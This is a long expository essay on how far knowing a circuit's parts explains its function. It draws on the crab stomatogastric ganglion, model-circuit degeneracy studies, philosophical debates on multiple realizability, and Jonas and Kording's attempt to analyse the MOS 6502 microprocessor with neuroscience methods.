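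O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) came close to the necessary experiment by stimulating the motor cortex of monkeys with light and electric current as they reached. The stimulation altered the reaches only to the extent that it moved the population's state within a small set of task-related directions. They concluded that a self-contained, low-dimensional system shapes the activity during reaching. This is better evidence for closure than any amount of explained variance, because disturbing activity outside the retained directions made little difference to the movement. However, they tested only the patterns that their stimulation produced, and other discarded patterns might have had an effect.

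A more decisive experiment would shift the discarded activity in many different ways during a reach, without changing $y$ at that moment, while recording the thalamus. If $y$ followed its predicted path after every shift, the description would be closed for that task. If $y$ left the path while the recorded inputs stayed the same, the discarded activity would be the likely cause. If the inputs also changed, the experimenter would have to add them to the rule and test whether the rule then predicted the new path.

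## The stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters: many parameter settings, one rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the muscles of the stomach. Physiologists have mapped its connections and can find the same neurons in one animal after another. The ganglion keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. In the motor cortex, by contrast, neuroscientists record from a small fraction of the neurons and do not know most of the connections among them. If knowing the parts is enough to explain any network, it should be enough to explain the stomatogastric ganglion.

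The ganglion produces a slow rhythm for chewing food and a faster one, the pyloric rhythm, for filtering it. The neurons of the pyloric circuit fire in bursts, which are clusters of spikes separated by silence. In crabs, as Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, the core of the circuit has one anterior burster (AB) neuron, two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, one lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and three to five pyloric constrictor (PY) neurons. All the chemical synapses in this core are inhibitory. A cycle takes about a second:

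1. The AB neuron, which can burst without any input, fires together with the PD neurons, to which it has an electrical connection. These three are the pacemaker, and they inhibit the LP and PY neurons.
2. The pacemaker falls silent. Inhibition has lowered the voltage of the LP and PY neurons, which activates a current called the H current. This current pushes their voltage back up, so they rebound from the inhibition with bursts of their own. The LP neuron recovers first, because its inhibition comes mostly through fast synapses from AB, while the PY neurons receive theirs mostly through slow synapses from PD.
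3. The PY neurons start to fire and inhibit the LP neuron, which stops. The LP neuron also inhibits the PY neurons, but only weakly.
4. The pacemaker bursts again and silences the PY neurons.

This account explains why the bursts come in the order PD, LP, PY, but it doesn't specify how strong each synapse has to be or how many ion channels of each kind a neuron needs.

### Twenty million model circuits

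Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) tested how precisely an animal must set these quantities. They expressed the quantities as conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a type of channel or synapse. Their model had three cells, one for the whole pacemaker (AB/PD), one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. Each cell had eight membrane currents, and seven synapses connected the cells.

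From an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they picked five versions of the AB/PD cell, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell. They gave each synapse a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and added a sixth setting of 1 for the three synapses onto the PY cell. At 0 the synapse is missing, and at 100 it almost fixes the voltage of the receiving cell while it is active. The number of possible networks is

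$$\underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{cells}} \times \underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 20{,}250{,}000,$$

and they simulated all of them, which took several months.

They called a network "pyloric-like" if its bursts came in the right order in every cycle, with the LP burst starting and ending before the PY burst did. They then measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including its period and the length of each burst. A network counted as "pyloric" if all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. They chose a fast, a medium and a slow pyloric network and, for each one, looked for other networks that differed from it by less than 10% on every feature.

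| Requirement | Networks that met it | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features in the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Within 10% of the fast network | 534 | 0.003% |
| Within 10% of the medium network | 633 | 0.003% |
| Within 10% of the slow network | 207 | 0.001% |

All 150 combinations of cells could produce a pyloric rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the pyloric networks, and it is also weak in real animals. Even among the few hundred networks that closely matched a chosen rhythm, most synapses varied over the full range. The choice of pacemaker mattered more, because the fast, medium and slow rhythms needed different versions of the AB/PD cell.

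However, Prinz and colleagues accepted an LP cell only if it rebounded within 250 milliseconds of weak inhibition, and a PY cell only if it took 300 to 500 milliseconds, so every combination began with roughly the right timing. The result is still informative because the cells that passed had very different conductances. For example, the sodium conductance of the six PY cells varied fivefold.

Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that structurally different parts or settings produce the same function.

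### Why the average circuit may not work

Golowasch and colleagues (2002) showed that building a model neuron from conductances averaged across several animals can fail, even when every measurement is accurate. They varied five conductances of a model neuron at random and collected the versions that fired one spike per burst. A neuron built with the average conductances of this group fired three spikes per burst.

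A simpler case shows why averaging working circuits can produce one that fails. Suppose a circuit works exactly when its two parameters satisfy $xy = 1$. One animal has the settings (4, 0.25) and another has (0.25, 4), so both circuits work. The average of their settings is (2.125, 2.125), whose product is about 4.5, so a circuit with those settings fails. The working settings lie on a curve, and the midpoint of two points on a curve usually lies off it.

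Combining values from different animals can also fail. Taking $x$ from the first animal and $y$ from the second gives (4, 4), which does not work even though each value comes from a healthy circuit. Averaging the logarithms would give (1, 1), which works, but an investigator would have to know the relation between $x$ and $y$ to choose that average.

### Variation in living neurons

Real animals vary this much too. *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior and different conductance densities* (Alonso and Marder, 2019) cites measurements in which individual components of the same identified neuron differed two- to sixfold between animals. But such measurements do not show that differences in one component compensate for differences in another.

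Grashow and colleagues (2010) tested whether this kind of compensation is possible in living cells. They used a dynamic clamp, a device that reads a neuron's voltage, calculates the current that an imaginary synapse or channel would pass at that voltage, and injects it into the cell. They used it to connect a living crab neuron to a simulated one so that each inhibited the other. The living neurons' properties, such as their firing rate in response to a fixed current, varied two- to sevenfold within each cell type. For each neuron, they tried all 49 combinations of seven synapse strengths and seven strengths of added H current. Despite the differences among the neurons, they could get similar rhythms by choosing suitable combinations. The two conductances can therefore compensate for differences among cells, but the experiment does not show that crabs adjust them for this purpose.

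### The shape of the set of working circuits

Prinz and colleagues could try only a few strengths for each synapse and 16 ready-made cells. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) let all 24 membrane conductances and seven synaptic conductances vary continuously. They simulated circuits with random settings and trained an artificial network to estimate how probable each setting was, given the features of a rhythm. They then gave this network 18 features of a rhythm recorded from a crab.

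The method found working circuits across wide ranges of many of the 31 parameters. Gonçalves and colleagues took two circuits with very different settings and found a continuous path between them along which the rhythm hardly changed. But when they moved off the path in the directions most likely to disrupt the rhythm, smaller changes were enough to break it down.

They also drew each parameter separately from its own range of working values. The resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm, just as (4, 4) fails when $xy$ must equal 1. Yet across all the working circuits, most pairs of parameters were only weakly correlated. An investigator could easily conclude from these correlations that the parameters barely depended on one another.

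A large number of parameters can hide a strict relation in this way. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of 31 parameters is 1, and the parameters are otherwise interchangeable. Their logarithms $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_{31}$ must then add up to zero. Since a sum that never changes has no variance, the correlation between any two of them is

$$\operatorname{corr}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = -\frac{1}{31 - 1} \approx -0.03.$$

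If the investigator holds 29 of the 31 parameters fixed, doubling one of the remaining two requires halving the other to keep the same rhythm.

Gonçalves and colleagues did the equivalent in their model by fixing all but two parameters at the values of a working circuit and testing which values of those two preserved the rhythm. The range was now narrow, and the two parameters were often strongly correlated. When they repeated this for 500 circuits, the strongest correlations were between conductances in the same cell. For example, a larger A current (a brief potassium current) went with a larger H current. Experiments on crustacean neurons had found the same relation. When researchers artificially increased the A current, the H current then increased too.

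### Circuits that match until something changes

Circuits with the same rhythm in one condition may behave differently in another. Crabs cannot regulate their body temperature, so their circuits have to work in both cold and warm water. In *Ih block reveals separation of timescales in pyloric rhythm response to temperature changes*, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) warmed crab ganglia from 11 to 21°C. The rhythm became about 1.75 times as fast, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle.

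They then blocked most of the H current with caesium. At 11°C the rhythm slowed from 1.2 to 0.9 cycles per second and the LP burst came earlier in the cycle, but the rhythm continued. Warming now made it only about 1.35 times as fast. It often slowed while the temperature was rising and sped up after the temperature had settled. Someone who tested the circuit only at 11°C would correctly conclude that the rhythm can continue without most of the H current, but would miss the current's role in keeping the response to warming smooth.

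Two circuits can also produce a rhythm by different mechanisms. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation*, Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) used the dynamic clamp to make pairs of living crab neurons inhibit each other and take turns bursting. In a "release" circuit, the active neuron's burst weakens, which frees its partner to fire. In an "escape" circuit, the inhibited neuron recovers while its partner is still active and shuts the partner off. The experimenters could switch a pair between the two mechanisms by changing the voltage at which the artificial synapses turned on.

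For some settings of the synapses and the H current, the two kinds of circuit had statistically indistinguishable burst rates and spike counts. Bursts took up about 42% of the cycle in release circuits and about 19% in escape circuits. Even so, Morozova and colleagues judged it practically impossible to identify an unknown circuit's mechanism from its normal spikes alone.

Strengthening the H current slowed release circuits because it prolonged the active neuron's burst, but it sped up escape circuits because it helped the inhibited neuron recover. An investigator who learned the current's effect in one circuit would therefore predict the wrong effect in the other.

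Neither mechanism was more robust overall. Escape circuits worked only when the strengths of the synapses and the H current were closely matched, while release circuits worked across a wide range of both. When the experimenters warmed the neurons from 10 to 20°C and kept the artificial currents unchanged, 9 of 15 release circuits stopped oscillating, but escape circuits kept a steady rhythm if their two neurons were similar. When the artificial currents also grew stronger and faster with temperature, both kinds of circuit kept oscillating, but only the escape circuits sped up. Similar behavior in one test is therefore weak evidence that two circuits are equivalent, since they may behave differently in another.

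Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) recount in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* that extreme temperatures also make the living pyloric circuit "crash" in different ways in different animals. To study such hidden differences, they analysed 7,690 model circuits, each with two cells that fired in alternation. They increased and decreased each membrane conductance in steps and measured how far the timing between the two cells shifted. Circuits that had been almost indistinguishable differed widely in how well they withstood these changes.

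The rhythm may withstand changes to some kinds of parameter better than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes 100 models of the pyloric circuit that produce similar rhythms with very different settings. The researchers changed either all the intrinsic conductances, which belong to the cells themselves, or all the synaptic ones, by random amounts of up to 100%. In every model, the rhythm survived synaptic changes more often than intrinsic ones.

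The comparison was uneven, though, because each model had 27 intrinsic conductances and only seven synaptic ones. If each change independently had a 95% chance of preserving the rhythm, the rhythm would survive all 27 intrinsic changes 25% of the time and all seven synaptic changes 70% of the time. The result shows that the intrinsic conductances are more sensitive as a group, but not that a typical one is more sensitive than a typical synapse.

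### How an animal could find a working setting

If only a small share of the possible settings work, an animal needs some way to reach them. When experimenters cut the nerve that brings chemical signals to the ganglion, the pyloric rhythm stops but returns over several days, often with different conductances in the circuit. The neurons seem to sense their own activity through the calcium that enters them and to adjust their channels when that activity is too high or too low.

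It is not obvious how this could restore the order of the bursts. A neuron's average activity is the same whether it fires before or after its neighbour. Stolting and Beer (2026) examined the problem in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* They built simplified networks of three units that burst in the pyloric order, then let two of the units regulate their own excitability $\theta_i$ by the rule

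$$\tau_i\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \rho\left(\langle o_i\rangle\right).$$

Here $\langle o_i\rangle$ is the unit's recent average output and $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the excitability changes. The function $\rho$ is zero when the average is on target, so the excitability then stops changing, regardless of the order of the bursts.

After Stolting and Beer disturbed the networks, this rule could restore the correct burst order in some but not in others, even when they optimised the targets for each network. It succeeded when, among the circuits that regulation could reach, only correctly ordered ones had the target average activity. If a badly ordered circuit had the same averages, regulation could settle there instead. The finding may explain why animals differ in how well they recover, but the model let only two parameters change, and real neurons can adjust many.

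Regulation must also allow neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses behave, to change the rhythm. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate to produce robust and modulable neuronal function* (2026) combines calcium regulation with a second controller for neuromodulators in a five-neuron model. The model has a fast rhythm and a slow one, and neuromodulation controls the slow one.

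Neuromodulators may also make animals' rhythms more alike. Schneider and colleagues removed the crab ganglion's natural supply of neuromodulators and added up to three peptides that activate the same current in different sets of neurons. At a medium concentration, mixtures of peptides reduced the differences between animals' rhythms but not between isolated LP neurons. The greater uniformity therefore probably came from interactions within the circuit, and studying the LP neuron alone would not have revealed it.

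### Different realizations or different settings?

Philosophers have long disputed cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* introduces the thesis with Hilary Putnam's example of pain. If humans and octopuses both feel pain but have very different nervous systems, then pain cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state. More generally, a kind is multiply realizable if different lower-level kinds can realize it. The pyloric rhythm is not a mental state, but we can still ask whether two crabs with different conductances realize it differently or use one mechanism with different settings.

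Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that two systems are a case of multiple realization only if they perform the same function in relevantly different ways and those differences contribute to the sameness of the function. In their phrase, the systems must be "differently the same". In a 2012 paper, they also required the systems to differ more in their parts than in what they do.

The pyloric circuit appears to meet this last requirement. In the 99 lobsters, the LP burst began on average 53% of the way through the cycle, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, while conductances in identified neurons can vary severalfold. These differences also help keep the timing consistent, since a larger H current can offset a larger A current. Kenneth Aizawa counts such compensatory differences as multiple realization. Carrie Figdor similarly argues that degeneracy in the brain makes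 multiple realizability a viable empirical hypothesis.

But it is doubtful that these circuits work in different *ways*. Many combinations of weight and distance can balance a see-saw, such as a heavy child near the middle and a light child at the end, but all of them use the same lever. Two crabs that differ only in their conductances may likewise have the same neurons, connections and rebound mechanism. Escape and release are better candidates for different realizations, because different neurons control the switch and the same intervention has opposite effects. Even so, the boundary between them is blurred, since Morozova and colleagues could move a circuit gradually from one mechanism to the other. The criteria are also hard to apply. Polger and Shapiro themselves denied in 2012 that camera eyes and insects' compound eyes were a case of multiple realization, then accepted in 2016 that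 they were.

A different objection is that a function limits which systems can perform it. Rosa Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain's signalling is so closely tied to its metabolism and self-maintenance that few other physical systems could do everything it does. Philosophers' usual examples, such as mousetraps, have a single well-defined purpose that many different mechanisms can serve. Cao is more open to multiple realization for narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions.

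The pyloric rhythm at one temperature is a narrow function of this sort. Prinz and colleagues expected fewer of their networks to qualify if the networks also had to respond properly to neuromodulators, and having to survive warming or recover from injury could exclude more. This supports Cao's point about the number of realizers, but the remaining networks would not necessarily need a particular value for each parameter. When Prinz and colleagues kept only the networks that closely matched one rhythm, the number fell from millions to hundreds, but most synapses still ranged from very weak or absent to very strong across those networks.

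Work on leeches gives another reason to be cautious about interpreting natural variation. Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, modelled the neurons that drive the heart muscles of six leeches and fed the model each animal's recorded input spikes. To reproduce the timing of each animal's bursts, they had to vary the relative synaptic strengths, but they could use the same intrinsic conductances for all six. Changing those conductances did not compensate for incorrect synaptic strengths. They had not measured the intrinsic conductances in those leeches, so the real values may have differed between animals, but the model could reproduce the differences in timing without such variation.

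The crab models were more sensitive to intrinsic changes than the leech models, but the tests measured different things. Any acceptable pyloric rhythm counted as a success in the crab models, whereas Günay and colleagues tried to match each leech's own timing. The leech motor neurons also receive their rhythm from other neurons, while the pyloric circuit generates its own.

### What the parts explained

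These researchers needed the wiring diagram to build their models and to work out why the LP neuron fires before the PY neurons. The diagram also explains why the bursts came in the reverse order in some networks that Prinz and colleagues tested. In those networks, the slow synapse onto the LP cell was strong and the fast one weak, with the opposite pattern for the PY cell, so the PY cell recovered first. But the diagram does not determine the rhythm. Networks with identical wiring and synaptic strengths behaved very differently when their cells differed, often for no obvious reason. In living crabs, cutting off the supply of neuromodulators can stop the rhythm even though the connections among the pyloric neurons remain in place.

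Measuring single parameters helped much less, apart from the weak LP-to-PY synapse. A synapse of 30 nanosiemens could belong to a working circuit or a broken one. The number of channels a neuron has also doesn't fully determine what they do, because the current through them depends on the neuron's voltage too, which all the other currents affect. Alonso and Marder calculated each current's share of the total at every moment in model neurons with similar bursting, and found that the conductances did not fully predict these shares.

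Relations among parameters explained much more. The balance between fast and slow synapses accounts for the order of the bursts, and the match between the synapses and the H current determines whether an escape circuit works. Onasch and Gjorgjieva found combinations of a few conductances that predicted how a circuit would respond to a particular change, even when they treated the remaining conductances as unknown. An investigator may therefore not need to know every value in the circuit, but does need to know which values to consider together. Likewise, two artificial networks with different weights may share the same dynamics or use different algorithms for the same task, and comparing their weights one at a time would not reveal which.

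## Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Physiologists know the crab's stomach circuit better than almost any other piece of nervous system, but they have no correct explanation to check their own against, as they would for a machine that people designed. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) used the example of such a machine to criticise research on cell death, his own field. Following his high-school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, he imagined biologists trying to repair his broken transistor radio.

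The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. In Lazebnik's story, the biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy a large supply of identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. They then remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see which damage stops the music. One researcher finds that the radio needs a long, extendable metal object, evidently the antenna, and names it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that some radios work without it and need a graphite object instead, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers the switch that determines which object the radio uses.

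All of these findings are true, and they would help if the fault were a burnt part that looked different from its counterpart in a working radio, but not if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. The crab circuit presents the same difficulty. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a standard quantitative language for describing circuits, like the one engineers have. His experiment was imaginary, and he admitted that he might be exaggerating the weakness of purely experimental work.

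### The chip and its correct description

Jonas and Kording (2017) did a real test of this kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. It has 3,510 switching transistors. Each has three terminals, and the voltage on one, the gate, determines whether current can pass between the other two.

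Jonas and Kording used a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only their startup.

Engineers can describe what the chip is doing throughout. It repeats one cycle:

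1. Fetch the next instruction, which is a number stored in memory.
2. Decode it, turning the number into control signals that switch parts of the chip on and off.
3. Carry it out. For an addition, the control signals send two numbers to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds them. At least one of them usually comes from a register, a small store that holds eight binary digits.
4. Put the result in a register or in memory, and fetch the next instruction.

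The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. A NAND gate, for example, can have two transistors in series between its output wire and ground, with another component pulling the wire's voltage up. The voltage falls only when both transistors conduct. If a high voltage stands for 1, the output is 0 exactly when both inputs are 1. Nine NAND gates are enough to build a one-bit adder.

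The description above includes nothing specific to the games, such as a gorilla or an alien, because the games are lists of instructions in memory outside the chip. Jonas and Kording judged each method by whether it led towards this description, which has several levels, from the instruction cycle down to the transistor.

### Analyses of single parts

The wiring diagram came first. Two years earlier, Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, had developed a method that sorts neurons into types by their connections. It assumes that two neurons of types $m$ and $n$, at distance $d$ from each other, connect with a probability such as

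$$p = p_{\min} + \frac{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}{1 + \exp\left[(d - \mu_{mn})/\lambda_{mn}\right]},$$

where $\mu_{mn}$ is the distance at which connections between those types become rare and $\lambda_{mn}$ is how gradually they do so. The algorithm searches for the types and parameters that best account for the observed wiring. In the mouse retina, it recovered broad classes of cell that anatomists already recognised.

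Jonas and Kording applied the method to a region of the chip that contains three registers, called X, Y and S, and it sorted the transistors there into types. Transistors of one type hold a digit in step with the clock. Two other types mostly served as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. Jonas and Kording presented this result as a success in 2015, but in 2017 they described it as nowhere near an understanding of the processor.

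Both verdicts are reasonable. All the transistors are physically of one kind, so the algorithm did well to group them by role using only their wiring and layout. But Jonas and Kording identified the roles by consulting the original schematics. Without those, an investigator would still have had to work out what each group of transistors did.

They then lesioned every transistor in turn and checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first frame.

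| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

About 5% of the transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors carry out simple operations that any program might use, so it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as the usual reasoning would. If Donkey Kong has to subtract while it starts up and the other two games do not, a transistor needed only for subtraction will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tries a fourth game that also subtracts.

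Jonas and Kording's lesion was unusual because it held the transistor's gate on, leaving the switch permanently closed. Cutting the transistor out would have left the switch open and might have stopped a different set of games. The scoring was also coarse, since a record of whether a game starts contains even less information than the right-or-wrong scores that could not distinguish the two adders.

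To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switches from off to on as spikes. For Space Invaders, they plotted each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps against the brightness of the pixel the system had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of their tuning curves had a single smooth peak, like those of textbook neurons. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness, and suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game.

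A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the start-up has two equally long stages. In the first, 90% of the pixels are dark and a certain transistor spikes 10 times per interval. In the second, 40% are dark and it spikes 30 times, because the program is doing something else. Within each stage, the transistor ignores the pixels entirely. Its average over all dark pixels is nevertheless

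$$\frac{0.9 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 30}{0.9 + 0.4} \approx 16,$$

and over all bright pixels it is about 27. An experimenter who plotted these averages would see a transistor that prefers bright pixels.

### Analyses of many parts at once

In the remaining analyses, Jonas and Kording looked at transistors together. They took 64 with about average activity and recorded which of them spiked at each moment during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Neuroscientists call such a pattern a spike word. The number of transistors that spiked together was very different from what independence predicts, even though most pairs were almost uncorrelated.

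The two results are compatible because weak correlations add up. If every pair among 64 transistors has a correlation of only 0.05, the number active at once varies with

$$1 + 63 \times 0.05 \approx 4.2$$

times the variance that independent transistors would produce. Populations of real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, and neuroscientists often hope that it will reveal how the neurons interact. The chip produces it with nothing more than simple switches.

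Next, they averaged activity within five regions of the chip, much as an electrode outside the cells picks up the combined activity of nearby neurons. Like brain signals, the averages had different rhythms in different regions, and their power fell off with frequency roughly as a power law, which some neuroscientists interpret as a sign that a system has organised itself near a critical point. Jonas and Kording had expected the chip's activity to concentrate in a few sharp frequencies. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moved through the chip.

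They used the same five regions to test Granger causality, a method for inferring influence from prediction. An analyst predicts signal $Y$ from its own past, then adds the past of signal $X$ and checks how much the error shrinks. A common measure is

$$F_{X \to Y} = \ln\frac{\text{variance of the error without } X}{\text{variance of the error with } X},$$

which is zero when $X$ doesn't help. The version Jonas and Kording used also takes the other recorded regions into account, so that $X$ gets credit only for what they do not already predict.

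The analysis correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it also indicated that two parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers during Pitfall. An investigator who did not already know the chip could not have told which results were correct.

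Finally, Jonas and Kording used all 3,510 transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates the activity $x_i(t)$ of every transistor as a sum of a few shared time courses,

$$x_i(t) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_{ik}\,h_k(t),$$

where neither the time courses $h_k$ nor the weights $w_{ik}$ may be negative. They settled on six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared each component with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the chip's clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

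The clock and the read/write signal are real, and the chip depends on them. But someone who learned only that the chip has a clock and alternates between reading and writing would know nothing about instructions, registers or addition. Without the list of 25 known signals, the six components would also have been unlabelled curves, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

The study does not support the population doctrine over the neuron doctrine. Its analyses of many transistors fell short, as did those of single transistors, even though the recording was complete and had no noise. Retellings tend to focus on the Donkey Kong transistors, which makes the study sound like a case against studying parts one at a time.

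The chip has a closed description that none of these methods found. Between instructions, the seven bytes in its registers, together with the contents of memory and any input, determine what the program does next. Methods that look for large shared patterns of activity are unlikely to pick out these variables. The clock accounts for a great deal of activity because it changes every cycle and affects much of the chip, but a bit in a register may stay the same for thousands of cycles and then determine which way the program branches.

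Linear methods can also miss the relationship between a one-bit adder's inputs and its sum digit. If the three inputs are random and independent, the sum digit has zero correlation with each of them, and knowing any two does not help to predict it. The carry has a correlation of 0.5 with each input, so a linear analysis would detect it.

### Objections to the comparison

Jonas and Kording posted the study online in 2016, and it divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented it at an MIT workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

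Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison misleading. Brains are redundant, so other circuits can take over when one fails. They also respond variably to the same situation, and their connections change as they learn. In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, he also proposed the reverse experiment of studying a brain with a logic analyser, an instrument engineers use to record digital signals in chips. He argued that it would fail completely because a brain is not a digital chip, so it should be no surprise that methods for brains fail on chips.

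Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. This seems right for redundancy and variability. Redundancy makes lesions in animals hard to interpret because the animal may recover by other means. The chip cannot recover, yet lesioning it was still uninformative. The chip also behaves the same way on every run, so there is no need to average over repeats.

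The microprocessor study shows that a sharp tuning curve or a regional rhythm can come from a system in which the usual interpretation is false. A neuroscientist who relies on that interpretation therefore needs further reason to believe it. Newsome and colleagues had such a reason for area MT from their lesion and stimulation experiments. The microprocessor study cannot show that neuroscience's methods fail on brains, because a method can fail on one kind of system and work on another, as Sejnowski's reverse experiment establishes.

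A more damaging objection is that starting a video game uses almost every function the chip has, so it isolates none of them. Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, but say they kept to the games because neuroscientists can't make a brain run custom code. Many neuroscientists, however, design tasks around a single variable, as Newsome and colleagues did with moving dots. The microprocessor study is therefore a fairer test of large recordings made during rich behaviour than of experiments like that one.

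A better experiment on the chip would use two programs, one that only adds and another that is identical except that it compares the same numbers digit by digit. Transistors needed only for the adding program would probably belong to the adder or its controls. The experimenter could then vary the numbers and see which sums each lesion made wrong. In slides for a talk on the study, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording similarly suggested studying tuning by running many programs and relating the transistors' activity to the instructions. He wrote "No idea!" about how to make the analyses of spike words, regional rhythms and Granger causality work.

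Critics can also say that the tools were basic. Medical Xpress (2017) notes that Jonas and Kording did not try every existing method, and they call their own use of the methods naïve. Their factorization was linear, and the data varied little because the games only started up. They expected some improvement from nonlinear methods and methods that look for structure at several levels.

The most obvious omission is stimulation. Benster suggests setting the inputs of a small group of transistors directly and watching the output. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so eight trials are enough to determine its output for every possible input. Finding those inputs is difficult, because there are about 7 billion ways to choose three transistors from 3,510. The wiring diagram would greatly narrow the search, since only nearby connected groups are worth trying. Benster thinks that combining stimulation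 with the wiring diagram could recover the hierarchy that engineers describe, but doubts that the approach would work on brains, because nobody knows what their modules are or whether they have this kind of hierarchy.

Another objection is that the chip's activity depends heavily on the program it runs, whereas in the brain, as Sejnowski puts it, "the software is the hardware". *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist who writes as vigji, develops the idea. Engineers deliberately made the layers of a computer independent, so that transistor designers and game programmers could ignore each other's work. Learning and development gradually adjust all the parts of a brain according to how the whole animal fares, and cannot redesign one layer in isolation. On this view, one should expect neurons, but not transistors, to correspond to things in the world, as the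 Jennifer Aniston neuron seems to.

This is a good reason to discount the tuning to pixel brightness. Any part of the system that represents brightness would be a memory location, and what it represents would change with the program. The objection is weaker against the other results, because Jonas and Kording were trying to understand the processor, not the games, and registers and adders do the same job in every program. The argument from gradual learning is also a conjecture, and vigji asks whether anyone has made it more rigorously.

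One weakness of the study is that Jonas and Kording scored the results themselves. They chose the methods, already knew how the processor worked, and decided whether each result amounted to a satisfying understanding. Jonas says in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that the goal was to highlight deficiencies in the understanding that such methods provide. Their knowledge helped them name the clusters and components, which could have made the methods look better than they were, but it may also have made real progress look trivial. A stricter test would give the recordings to analysts who did not know what the machine was and score their descriptions of it.

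### Simulating the chip and understanding it

One attempt to reverse-engineer the 6502 succeeded completely, and the study depended on it. James, Silverman and Silverman described this work in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (2010). They had no digital copy of the design because the chip's makers had drawn it by hand. They photographed the chip's surface, stripped it down to the lowest layer and photographed that, then traced the shapes in each layer. Transistors and connections occur where certain layers overlap, so they could work out the whole wiring diagram from the traced shapes. They made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected each one as they went.

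The resulting simulation worked immediately. The team then applied the same technique to the Atari's graphics chip. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the two simulated chips together ran real Atari games.

This simulation predicts everything the chip does, including the effects of any lesion, but a person could run it knowing only how a transistor switches. It includes the adder but doesn't show which transistors form it. To learn what the chip does with two numbers, that person would have to run the simulation on them, and there are 65,536 pairs of eight-digit binary numbers. An engineer who knows that a certain group of transistors adds can describe the result for every pair in one sentence. The engineer can also predict that 255 plus 1 will give 0 and a carry, and can recognise an adder in another chip that uses different gates.

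Jonas and Kording call wiring diagrams the crucial first step towards simulating the whole system. The chip's wiring was enough for a simulation because every transistor follows the same known rule. Neurons do not all follow one known rule, which is one reason why the wiring of the stomach circuit does not determine its rhythm.

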